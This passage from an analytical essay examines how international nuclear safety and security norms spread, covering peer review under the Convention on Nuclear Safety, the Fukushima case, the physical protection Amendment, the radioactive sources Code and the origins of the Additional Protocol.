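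The content of the proposal is harder to reconcile with that claim. Optimisation asks operators to go below the limit where they reasonably can, whereas the NRC defines its graded approach as a way to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit. On that reading, optimisation adds very little to the principle of limitation. The executive order behind the change also attacked the scientific basis of both ALARA and the model. This looks like the norm beginning to decay in one country, although the dispute is framed as one about how to apply it. The decay need not spread to other countries. The European Union adopted the lower whole-body limit even though the United States refused it in 1991, and a hospital in Germany can protect its staff whatever the NRC decides. The United States is therefore not a critical state for this norm, as it would be for a norm on nuclear weapons.

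## Reactor safety after Chernobyl: peer review in place of binding rules

Legislators can copy a dose limit, which is a number, or a rule for transport packages, which have to pass a test. Reactor safety is harder to write into a rule because it depends on the plant's design and site, the people who run it, and whether the regulator can make them stop operating it. Before 1986, most governments treated these as domestic matters. The IAEA could offer them standards and, from 1982, visits by foreign experts to plants whose owners wanted the visits.

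### What Chernobyl changed

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test. The reactor exploded, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout.

Foreign governments were angry about both the accident and the Soviet Union's silence about it, and the silence was easier to address. Within five months of the accident, the Agency prepared two treaties and its General Conference adopted them, according to an essay published by Middle Temple, a London lawyers' society. The Soviet Union did not obstruct them, since its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for a warning system in May. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to promptly report an accident whose effects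 may cross a border. The Convention on Assistance sets the terms on which states request and provide help. Neither treaty requires anyone to run reactors more safely.

Work on prevention began with a panel of senior specialists who advise the Director General. The panel, now called the International Nuclear Safety Group, introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the accident. In 1988 it set out basic principles for all nuclear power plants. Under these principles, the operator bears the prime responsibility for safety, a separate regulator checks the operator, and the plant has several layers of protection so that one failure does not release radioactivity. In 1991 the panel defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety the overriding attention it deserves.

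The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in 1986, when it was relying on a Soviet account that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 it gave more weight to flaws in the reactor's design, but it kept the phrase and applied it to the designers and regulators too. The idea worked very well as framing, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because any plant could have a poor safety culture and no government would publicly oppose a good one. Criticism of Soviet reactor design, by contrast, concerned only one country's engineers. However, outsiders find it much harder to check attitudes to safety than to check equipment.

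### A treaty without technical standards

A treaty on running reactors safely came eight years after Chernobyl. By then, the break-up of the Soviet bloc had left Soviet-designed reactors in countries that Western governments could press and were willing to help. According to the IAEA record of the diplomatic conference, experts met seven times in Vienna between May 1992 and February 1994 to draft the treaty. The conference approved their draft as the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996.

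The treaty's duties come largely from safety principles that the Agency had published the year before (IAEA 2024). Each party must have a nuclear safety law and a regulator with enough authority, money and competent staff. It must also hold the licence holder responsible, ensure that each plant's safety is assessed, and prepare for emergencies. The treaty covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, so it excludes research reactors and fuel factories.

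Articles 4 to 6 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) combine firm duties with loose ones. A party "shall" pass the necessary laws, report on what it has done, review its existing plants and make all reasonably practicable improvements. The provision on closing plants is looser and leaves a government plenty of room to keep an old reactor running. If a plant cannot be brought up to standard, the party "should" shut it down as soon as practically possible, and may consider its energy supply and the economic effects when it chooses the date.

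The drafters deliberately avoided technical standards. In the preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the parties commit themselves to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards, and note that experts can keep the Agency's guidance up to date. This was a sensible reason, given how long the radiation advice of 1977 has remained in American law. Governments also had more self-interested reasons. A detailed code would have put some working reactors in breach immediately, and the leading nuclear states, each with its own rules and manufacturers, would have had to agree on whose code to adopt. Governments also wanted each state to stay responsible for its own plants, as the preamble confirms.

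Lawyers call this treaty an incentive convention, a term the IAEA's *Nuclear Law Institute* (2022) also uses for a later treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste. The idea is that governments have their own reasons to comply, because an accident in one country damages public trust in nuclear power in all of them. Scrutiny by other governments is meant to supply any motivation that is missing.

The peer review follows a fixed timetable, usually every three years. For the meeting of April 2026, parties had to submit national reports by 1 September 2025 on what they had done under each article. Other parties could send written questions until 15 December, and answers were due by 16 March. In Vienna the delegations then split into seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Of the 87 parties that attended, 79 gave a presentation to their group,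 and most of those took further questions. The group then agreed on a review that listed good practices, challenges and suggestions.

The groups decide by consensus, so an assessment needs the agreement of the state under review. Nobody can fine a party that ignores a challenge or suspend one that files no report. The only consequence is that the same foreign officials can ask about it again three years later.

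### Missions to plants and regulators

Review meetings depend on what governments report about themselves. The Agency's missions make their own observations on site, but only by invitation. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), led by Agency staff and made up mostly of people who work at plants in other countries, visits a power plant and compares what it sees with the IAEA safety standards. It then proposes improvements, and a follow-up team normally visits about 18 months later to check progress.

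World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* cites Agency figures from 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018, in which teams found that plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on more than 95 per cent of the issues. The Agency was then running six to eight missions a year. The world has well over 150 nuclear power sites, so at that pace an average plant would host a new review only about once every twenty years. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl, runs its own reviews and coordinates them with the Agency's.

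The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) applies the same method to the regulator. The Agency formed it from several older services and carried out the first full mission in France in 2006. The regulator first assesses itself against the standards. Senior regulators from other countries then interview its staff, watch an inspection, and write recommendations and suggestions, with recommendations carrying more weight. A follow-up is due two to four years after the main mission, according to the Japanese industry forum JAIF. *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety* (Dalton, 2026) describes a follow-up in March 2026 that checked Belgium's response to a 2023 mission.

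The Agency describes the regulatory review as a mutual learning mechanism and as "neither an inspection nor an audit". In its mission reports, it warns readers not to compare the number of recommendations made to different countries. The warning is fair, because the teams and the scope differ from one mission to the next. But it also removes the easiest way for a newspaper or a parliament to notice that the national regulator has done badly, and an incentive system relies on the embarrassment this would cause.

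### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), hosted an IRRS mission from 25 to 30 June 2007. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led ten experts from nine countries. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) lists 17 good practices, 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions.

NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and was attached to the ministry's energy agency. The reviewers nevertheless found it "effectively independent" of the energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. They recommended that inspectors be able to enter a plant and question people at any time, because Japanese law confined them to set periods. They also noticed that Japan had no legal requirements for accidents worse than those a plant's designers had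 planned for, and wrote that this was because people in Japan considered the plants safe enough already. They suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to such accidents. The executive summary lists five high-priority matters, and neither severe accidents nor access for inspectors is among them.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled the emergency generators and switchgear in its basements. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. In the IAEA's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, Director General Yukiya Amano wrote that a major cause was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. The Agency's reviewers had recorded that assumption in 2007 in almost the same words. The report concludes that their suggestions on severe accidents "did not stimulate further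 efforts". Measures against such accidents remained voluntary, as they had been since 1992, and operators had done little. Japan had not invited the Agency back for a follow-up.

In its 2015 report, the Agency was fairly hard on Japan and much gentler on its own review mission. It repeated the mission's finding that NISA was effectively independent without examining whether the finding was right. It also said the reviewers had wanted the law to reflect NISA's independence from the ministry, when they had written only about independence from the energy agency inside the ministry. Greenpeace (2018) criticized the report on other grounds, arguing that it presented uncertainties as facts. The Agency made the most damaging admission itself when, in slides about the report, it described most of the 45 observations and lessons as not new (IAEA 2016). Specialists had already known most of what they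 needed to know, but the system for passing on that knowledge had not made anyone act.

Some of the plant's safety gaps were common in other countries too. Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the plant, had not planned for an accident in several reactors at once, or for one in which outside help could not get through. According to the 2015 report, this was typical international practice at the time. Reviewers who judge a plant by what is normal in their own countries are unlikely to catch a mistake that those countries also make.

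After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which took over duties that several bodies had shared. In 2013 Japan made protection against severe accidents compulsory. Philippe Jamet, who had given the Agency's closing remarks at the 2007 mission, led a new IRRS mission in January 2016. He told reporters that the inspection system was still "very complex and very rigid" and that inspectors should be free to go anywhere at any time, according to the Associated Press story *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who had assisted the team, told the Associated Press that the 2007 mission had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted on it.

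This time Japan changed its inspection law, and in January 2020 a follow-up team found that it had strengthened its inspections (World Nuclear News, *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*). The advice of 2007 had produced a result only after some thirteen years, during which three reactors melted down. The case is both a failure of peer review and evidence that it works once a government wants to listen. The failure matters more, because a safety review is most useful before an accident.

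### The Swiss amendment

After Fukushima, governments had a second chance to write firmer rules into the convention. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment, described in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) of the conference that considered it. It would have required parties to design and build new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land for years. It would also have applied the same objectives to existing plants, which would have been expensive. In April 2014 the parties voted to call a diplomatic conference, where the amendment would need a two-thirds majority.

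Russia and the United States opposed the proposed amendment, diplomats told Reuters. Opponents argued that it would get stuck in national parliaments for years, according to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). A European diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* gave another reason, calling it "a matter of national sovereignty". The opponents were right about the delay, since three-quarters of the parties would have had to ratify the amendment. But this does not explain the refusal, because the parties could have adopted the amendment and issued a declaration to cover the wait. The opponents probably did not want a legal duty to refit old reactors, or foreign governments judging whether they had met it.

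The conference met on 9 February 2015 with 71 parties present. Its president was Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and later the IAEA's Director General. When it was clear that the Swiss text could not win general agreement, he put forward a declaration as "an alternative consensus outcome", a phrase quoted by the IAEA. The parties adopted the declaration unanimously.

The *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015), made under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, contains three principles. New plants are to prevent accidents and avoid early or large radioactive releases. Operators of existing plants are to assess them regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. National rules are to take account of the IAEA safety standards. The German government's page on the declaration calls it a political commitment, meaning that it does not legally bind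 any party.

Hans Wanner, the director of the Swiss nuclear inspectorate ENSI, called the outcome "a success for Switzerland" in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. He had a point about the content, since most of the Swiss idea survived for new plants. The European Union had made a similar objective binding on its members in 2014. For older reactors elsewhere, the declaration added little to what Article 6 of the convention already required. In terms of the norm life cycle, Switzerland was a norm entrepreneur whose proposal everybody endorsed but almost nobody formally adopted unless they had already agreed with it.

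### The review meeting of April 2026

By April 2026 the Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 parties, including the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The convention's *Summary Report* (2026) records how much they participated in the tenth review meeting.

| Stage of the review | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| National reports | 13 parties filed none and 11 filed late |
| Written questions | 5,481 asked; 5,246 answered on time, 156 late, 79 not at all |
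| Parties that asked no questions | 33 |
| Attendance in Vienna | 87 of 98 |
| Findings | 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges, 57 suggestions |

Thirteen parties filed no report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant, so the other parties would have learned little about reactors from their reports. It matters more that China, which is building more reactors than any other country, filed late, and that Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three parties that did not answer the questions they received.

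The grading was also uneven. The parties had introduced checklists so that all groups would apply the same test for good practices, but they found that the groups still used different methods and reached different results. The findings also tend to be mild. Switzerland, for example, received four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts, according to ENSI (2026). The parties identified much the same staffing problem across the whole industry, so the finding was unlikely to embarrass Switzerland.

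The public sees only part of the peer review. When the meeting opened, the Agency's website carried the national reports of only twelve parties. The Agency was to publish the others 90 days after the meeting, except those whose governments objected.

### Endorsement, adoption, conduct and excuses

Almost every government with a reactor has endorsed the norm that a state should let foreign experts examine its nuclear safety. In 2006 the General Conference urged members to consider the new regulatory reviews, and in 2026 the parties to the convention reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration. Nearly as many governments have joined the convention, with Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, the one conspicuous exception. The convention requires parties to report and answer questions, but not to invite a mission or do what it recommends.

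The evidence on conduct is mixed. The 95 per cent rate for plant missions is encouraging, but the Agency was evaluating its own programme, counted unfinished work as success, and could study only plants that had volunteered. A proper test would compare them with similar plants that hosted no mission. The issues also differ in who can fix them. A plant manager can rewrite a procedure or retrain a shift within 18 months, whereas the main faults in Japan lay in legislation and the structure of a ministry, which NISA could not change by itself. The IAEA noted in its review of nuclear safety in 2024 that the independence of regulators still comes up in mission reports.

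Critics who call peer review polite and selective are therefore largely right about its limits. The host decides whether to invite a team and agrees the scope, and the reviewers know that their own countries will be reviewed in turn. Defenders reply that politeness gets reviewers access. Lacoste's team saw internal documents and talked to officials for a week, and no government would have allowed a hostile inspector to do that. A regulator that wants more staff or a better law can also quote foreign experts to its own finance ministry. Peer review probably helps most when regulators already want to improve, and least when the regulator, the industry and the government are all overconfident.

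The excuses suggest that the norm is nonetheless real. Shunichi Tanaka, Japan's chief regulator in 2016, publicly accepted the criticism of his inspection system and promised to work on it. The American and Russian governments opposed the Swiss amendment but agreed to its aims. Even during a war, Ukraine thought it necessary to report to its peers at the 2026 meeting that it could only partially fulfil its obligations, because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blames Russia for preventing the Ukrainian authorities from regulating the plant.

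## Guarding nuclear material and radioactive sources: guidelines, pledges and a treaty

Someone who stole enough plutonium could build a bomb with it, and a radiation source stolen from a hospital could contaminate a neighbourhood. Specialists call guarding such material physical protection. Governments treat it as police or military business and tell each other much less about it than about reactor safety. Nilsson (2025), who had run the IAEA's nuclear security office for nine years, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* that physical protection "remains a solely national responsibility". The Agency's guidance has still spread, first because exporting countries wrote it into supply contracts, and later because governments made public pledges that the Agency could count.

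### A condition of supply

A panel of experts wrote the Agency's first recommendations on physical protection in 1972. The Agency issued a revised version in 1975 as Information Circular 225, or INFCIRC/225, and the text has kept that name through five revisions. It bases the level of protection on what a thief could do with the material. Category I, which needs the most protection, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. These thresholds are well below the amounts the Agency estimates are needed for a bomb, about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of HEU.

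INFCIRC/225 is not binding, but governments that wanted to buy nuclear fuel usually had to promise to follow it. In 1978 the main exporting countries, which now meet as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made adequate physical protection a condition of supply, and Congress wrote a similar condition into American law. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the United States then had 27 cooperation agreements, under which partners guaranteed to protect any American material they received. INFCIRC/225 served as the standard for that protection. Before each transfer, American officials also obtained a written assurance that the partner would keep to the agreement.

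Checking that the partner keeps its promise is harder, because the agreements give American officials no right to enter the buildings where the material is stored. Teams visit when the host allows it and compare what they find with the IAEA guidelines. In 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, they found the guidelines were met about half the time. The teams had not picked sites at random, and had not systematically visited the countries with the riskiest material, so the true rate could be higher or lower. In 2015 GAO identified 11 key sites, holding more than 3,500 kilograms of American HEU, that no team had visited for over 20 years.

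In 2009 GAO auditors visited five foreign research reactors where the United States had paid for security upgrades, and still found shortcomings at four. Guards at two of them had never practised responding to an emergency with outside forces, and staff at one did not search visitors before letting them into areas with nuclear material.

An exporter has the most leverage just before a sale. American law requires agreements to let the United States demand the material back if a partner without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards, but this right does not cover poor guarding. The exporter can refuse the next shipment, but that has little effect if a research reactor already has enough fuel for decades.

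### The convention and its Amendment

Governments did accept a binding rule for material in transit, since a shipment crosses other countries' territory. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026) opened for signature on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987. Its protection requirements covered civilian material only while it was in international transport. They applied to a cask of plutonium on a ship from France to Japan, but not to the same cask in a warehouse at either end. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, now counts 163 states as parties to the convention.

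In May 2001, four months before the attacks of 11 September, experts convened by the Director General recommended extending the convention. The attacks gave urgency to this existing proposal, but the parties did not adopt the Amendment until July 2005. It requires each party to run a system of physical protection for its domestic nuclear material and facilities. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* notes that parties must also share information about sabotage and credible threats of it.

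The Amendment also lists twelve fundamental principles, including a security culture modelled on the safety culture of the 1980s. Parties must apply them only as far as is "reasonable and practicable", and Belgium declared when it ratified that they "do not, in themselves, constitute legal obligations". The detailed levels of protection stayed in INFCIRC/225, where experts can revise them without a treaty conference. As with reactor safety, governments accepted a general duty and kept the technical standard voluntary.

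### Eleven years to enter into force

The Amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties to the original convention. About 110 states belonged to it in 2005, so some 75 ratifications would have been enough. But other countries kept joining the old convention without accepting the Amendment, which raised the target. By April 2016 the target was 102, and Nicaragua's ratification met it, according to *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month* (Tabirian, 2016). The Amendment entered into force on 8 May.

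The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists the date each state ratified the *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. The dates fall into three periods, divided by the first of four Nuclear Security Summits and the day the target was met.

| Period | States that ratified | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 to the eve of the first summit, April 2010 | 35 | 7 |
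| First summit to 8 April 2016 | 67 | 11 |
| 9 April 2016 to April 2025 | 35 | 4 |

In April 2009 President Barack Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He held the first summit in Washington a year later, and others followed in Seoul, The Hague and again in Washington. About 50 leaders attended each, and the organisers expected them to bring something to announce. Ratifying a treaty that their governments had already approved in principle was a convenient choice. In the four weeks to 8 April 2016, around the last summit, 11 states ratified it. A summit document reported in The NEWS's *Nuclear materials* (2016) named eight of them, including Pakistan, Cameroon and the Marshall Islands. Most of the eight were not summit participants, so evidently someone had also lobbied states outside the summits.

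The table slightly overstates the summits' effect, because annual ratifications had already risen from five in 2006 to 11 in 2009, before the summits began. No summit year before 2016 had more than 12. The summits seem to have sustained a pace that would otherwise have slowed, and to have led the last few states to ratify sooner.

The United States itself contributed to the delay. The Senate approved the Amendment in 2008, but Congress did not pass the necessary changes to criminal law until June 2015, and the country ratified on 31 July that year. American diplomats spent most of the summit period urging other governments to ratify when their own had not. This may have made the campaign somewhat less credible, though 83 states had ratified before the end of 2014.

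Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point for a norm at one-third of states, or about 65 for the Amendment. It reached that number in February 2013, but no cascade followed. Ten states ratified in 2013, 12 in 2014 and seven in 2015, much as in the years before. Although it spread slowly, the Amendment gained nearly all the critical states. Of the 22 countries that NTI lists as holding at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, all but Iran and North Korea have ratified. The land-mine ban, by contrast, spread quickly but without its critical states.

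### Radioactive sources and the letter to the Director General

In 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. They shared out the glowing caesium inside, and four people died. Radioactive sources like this cannot fuel a nuclear bomb, but someone could spread them with ordinary explosives, and thousands of hospitals and factories have them. This danger drew far more attention after September 2001, and in September 2003 the Board of Governors approved a much stronger version of the code of conduct on such sources, first agreed in 2000.

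The Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources applies to the three most dangerous of the Agency's five categories of source. Under the Code, a state should have a law on radioactive sources, a regulator able to enforce it, and a national register covering at least the two highest categories. It should plan for lost, stolen or unwanted sources. Before it lets a company export a powerful source, it should check that the buyer has a licence and that the buyer's country can supervise the source.

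The Code is not legally binding, and the General Conference said so when it welcomed the text. One reason was surely that states have resisted giving up control to binding standards, a reluctance that Decker and Rauhut (2016) describe across the whole field in *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards*. A treaty would also have taken years to negotiate and ratify, as the Amendment later did, and many of the countries with the weakest control over sources had no regulator to carry it out. Those governments could not have complied with a binding Code, but they could support it in good faith as an aim.

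Because the Code has no legal force, the General Conference urged each government to write to the Director General, saying that it supports the Agency's work on radioactive sources and is working towards following the Code. The IAEA publishes lists of the governments that have written and of their points of contact for imports and exports, and makes available their answers to a questionnaire about their procedures. The letter needs no vote in parliament and creates no legal duty, but it puts a government's name to a specific text. The published list also lets exporters, journalists and neighbouring countries see which governments have not written.

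Governments pledged quickly at first. The G8 counted more than 70 commitments in July 2005, less than two years after the Board's approval, so the Code passed the one-third mark almost at once. IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at 153 on 30 June 2025. The Agency had 180 members that September, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*, so about 85 per cent had pledged. After the one-third mark, new pledges fell to about four a year. This reverses the usual life cycle of a norm, because when adoption requires only a letter, willing governments sign immediately, leaving only those that are reluctant or overstretched.

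Two later texts supplement the Code, and states commit to each one separately. The first, on imports and exports, has 140 adherents. The second covers disused sources, which governments must store, dispose of or send back at some expense. It dates only from 2017 and has 75 adherents, 26 of them added since 2023. But the Agency had also planned a code of conduct on the refusal of lawful shipments, and member states failed to agree on it, according to World Nuclear News' *Multinational effort to tackle denial and delay of shipments of radioactive material*. They were to be offered a joint statement to sign instead.

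### Where pledges and practice part

NTI's 2026 assessment, *What the data shows*, compares pledges with national rules. Of the 176 countries and areas it examined, 148 support the Code and 28 do not. Yet 54 have no security requirements for radioactive sources, and 90 keep no register. Even if all 28 non-supporters lack both, at least 26 governments that pledged to follow the Code have no security requirements, and at least 62 lack the register it calls for. In three years, eight more countries made the pledge, but only three introduced security requirements.

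Parties to the Amendment have similar gaps. Sixteen have not named an authority to carry it out. Of the 46 parties with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material, five, including India and South Africa, have not sent the IAEA the required report on their legislation. Only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with such sites or material require both realistic tests of their defences and regular mock attacks. Seven do not require operators to screen staff before hiring them.

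NTI works from public information, so its index mostly measures laws and commitments. It will overrate countries with good regulations but lax guards, and underrate those that guard their material well but keep their regulations secret. Outsiders have little to go on besides incident reports and advisory missions when judging how well a country protects its material in practice.

States report incidents voluntarily to an IAEA database. It held 4,626 incidents for the years 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Environment Africa Magazine (2026). Almost 55 per cent of these, about 400, happened during transport, and in more than 59 per cent of those cases the material has not been recovered. Transport is a weak point because material is easier to steal from a vehicle than from secure storage. The figures cannot show whether security is improving, because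 a country that starts looking for missing sources will report more of them, and some countries do not take part.

The International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends foreign experts to examine a state's security arrangements. It works on the same terms as the reactor missions, and much of what the experts find stays confidential. The IAEA counted 92 missions from 1995 to about 2020, fewer than four a year, and reports five in the year to June 2025, including one to the Mihama nuclear power plant in Japan. A state that hosts a mission shows some confidence in its guards, but the number of missions doesn't show whether states acted on the advice.

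### After the summits

Holgate (2025), who helped run the summits from the White House, wrote in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that nuclear security "is in a phase of regression". The summits produced 11 joint pledges that groups of states published as IAEA information circulars. Most are now dormant, and only the one on insider threats, INFCIRC/908, has gained new subscribers in the past five years. In 2014, 35 states promised that the people in charge of nuclear security would be "demonstrably competent", but Holgate finds that the idea has since vanished from discussion. A set of principles for companies that export reactors has lapsed, and the contact group meant to continue the summits' work is barely active.

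Funding has also declined. The Agency pays for most of its security work from voluntary contributions, and Holgate reports that both the fund and the number of donors are shrinking. In March 2026 the EU (2026), which has given nearly €67 million since 2003, told the Board of a "significant funding shortfall" in parts of the programme. American budgets for international cooperation on nuclear security were already falling before the Trump administration cut them further.

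Some of the decline was to be expected. Holgate herself points out that the summit years permanently removed many risks, leaving those that governments can only manage. Her figure of three advisory missions in 2024 is below the five or six a year before the pandemic, but close to the long-run average. Countries outside the old leadership have also become more active. In 2023 NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reported that the median score of Global South countries without weapons-usable material had risen 3.5 points since 2020. Since 2023 another 13 countries have joined the committee that reviews the Agency's security guidance.

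Nuclear security has deteriorated most in the United States and Russia, where it matters most. Between 2023 and 2026 the American score in the NTI index fell by ten points, the largest drop the index has recorded for any country, and the Russian score fell by seven. NTI blames suspended cooperation between countries, growing stocks of weapons-usable material, and weaker oversight. It says three American executive orders in 2025 undermined the nuclear regulator's independence.

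### The Agency and its sponsors

The Agency's claim to credit rests mainly on its texts. American negotiators could demand that a buyer protect its fuel, but the buyer could more easily accept an Agency standard, which its own experts might have helped to write, than an American one. The Agency also collects the letters, keeps the treaty records and trains officials. It held 144 training events on nuclear security in the year to June 2025. Commitments on disused sources have grown fastest since 2023, years after the last summit.

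The sponsors supplied the pressure and most of the money. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2019) notes that the Agency had helped states with security since the early 1970s but took on a more official role only after September 2001. The Board approved its first comprehensive plan against nuclear terrorism in 2002. Members still disagree about how large that role should be, and those who dislike it resist raising the regular budget. The Agency therefore depends on donors, who often choose the projects and countries they pay for. It also had no guidelines for prioritizing requests, and staff told GAO that they answered them as they arrived and as funds allowed.

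After 2016, when presidents stopped attending, ratifications of the Amendment fell by almost two-thirds and most of the joint pledges stopped gaining subscribers, while the Agency's routine work continued at roughly its old pace. This suggests that the presidents' involvement deserves much of the credit for the earlier ratifications and pledges, but not for the routine work. The Agency can write a standard and maintain it for decades, but it has seldom been able to make heads of government care about one.

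### Is nuclear security already a norm?

Anh (2025) argues in *Is Nuclear Security an International Norm?* that nuclear security is an international norm and that it shapes how states respond to the threat of nuclear terrorism. Anh agrees with critics that the field has no counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but holds that resolutions, conventions and informal initiatives have together established the norm.

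Anh has a good case on endorsement, the first of the four questions. The General Conference regularly reaffirms the importance of the Amendment, and 153 governments have endorsed the Code. Formal adoption of the Amendment is strong, with 137 states and Euratom as parties. Even South Africa, which Holgate calls a frequent sceptic of stronger nuclear security, ratified it in 2024. Adoption is much weaker for radioactive sources, where dozens of governments signed the letter and then passed no rules.

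The claim is weakest on governments' conduct. American teams found the guidelines met on about half of their visits before 2011, and nobody has published a comparable figure since. GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023) reports that American officials and experts still named inadequate physical security at sites abroad as a risk. Some governments have certainly changed their practices, but many of the best-documented changes, such as removing HEU from research reactors, came with American money and technicians, so it is hard to say how much the norm contributed.

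Hardly any government defends leaving plutonium unguarded, and those with reservations express them as limits on outside interference. Pakistan ratified the Amendment with a declaration that the convention gives no basis for action against its sovereign rights beyond what the text provides. At the Agency's 2024 security conference, opponents of a larger Agency role blocked agreement on the conclusions. They contested who may set and check the standard but did not reject the standard itself. The duty to guard nuclear material is therefore a norm, but the expectation that states will let others verify their guarding is not yet one. Most failures also happen at closed sites under secrecy rules, so a government that neglects its guarding rarely has to offer an excuse.

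The Agency began the sixth revision of INFCIRC/225 in 2024. The current edition dates from 2011, and NTI thinks it gives too little guidance on insiders, cyberattacks and new technology. Holgate expects the revision to show whether the members who want weaker guidance are gaining influence.

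## The Additional Protocol: a voluntary inspection standard

Many governments let outsiders count their uranium but not examine how it is guarded. In 1991 the Agency learned that a state could seem to honour its safeguards agreement while running a weapons programme next door to the rooms that inspectors visited. The Agency responded with a second, more intrusive agreement, the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. At least 146 states now have one in force. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt refuse it, and Iran has twice started applying it and later stopped.

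### Counting what a state declares

The standard safeguards agreement dates from the early 1970s and works like a bank audit. The government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and keeps accounts of whatever arrives, leaves or changes form. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and measure, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to notice promptly if enough material for one bomb has gone missing. Routine inspections cover only agreed points in declared facilities.

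The safeguards agreement gives the Agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material. If the Agency is not satisfied, it can request a special inspection at other locations. But a special inspection amounts to an accusation, and before 1991 the staff hardly ever looked beyond what governments had declared.

Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They correctly found the declared uranium in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the Agency the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Inspectors then found a weapons programme with thousands of staff, some of them working in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. After invading Kuwait,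 it had also planned to build a bomb quickly with the safeguarded fuel from its research reactors.

In 1992, laboratory analysis of samples the Agency had taken in North Korea contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. A year later, North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. The Agency's staff learned from this that sample analysis could expose a false declaration, but that a special inspection was a poor way to follow up.

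### Programme 93+2

Hans Blix, then Director General, told members that the Agency needed more information, including from their intelligence services, and access to places that governments had not declared. In February 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed the Agency's right to conduct special inspections. It also changed Code 3.1, the rule on new facilities, to require governments to send the design as soon as they decided to build. The deadline had normally been 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

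In 1993 the staff began a broader plan called Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and two-year deadline. They wanted proposals ready for the 1995 conference where parties would decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several governments volunteered plants for field trials. The staff then divided the proposals by legal basis. They argued that existing agreements already allowed inspectors to take samples in buildings they visited, make some visits unannounced, and use satellite images and published information. The Board let them go ahead with these measures in June 1995. Wider declarations and access to other places would need each state's consent. A committee of member states negotiated these measures from 1996, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

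Earlier shocks had often led to little. This one led to reform partly because the staff had a worked-out plan while governments were still embarrassed. Dividing the plan was also good tactics, because it put half of the plan into use within two years. But asking for consent to the rest conceded that states could refuse, and every state that has refused since has relied on that concession. The results of the two routes differ widely. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is now the only state with an ordinary agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not follow the revised Code 3.1, which the Agency regards as legally binding. By contrast, several states in that group have no Protocol.

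### Declarations, access and samples

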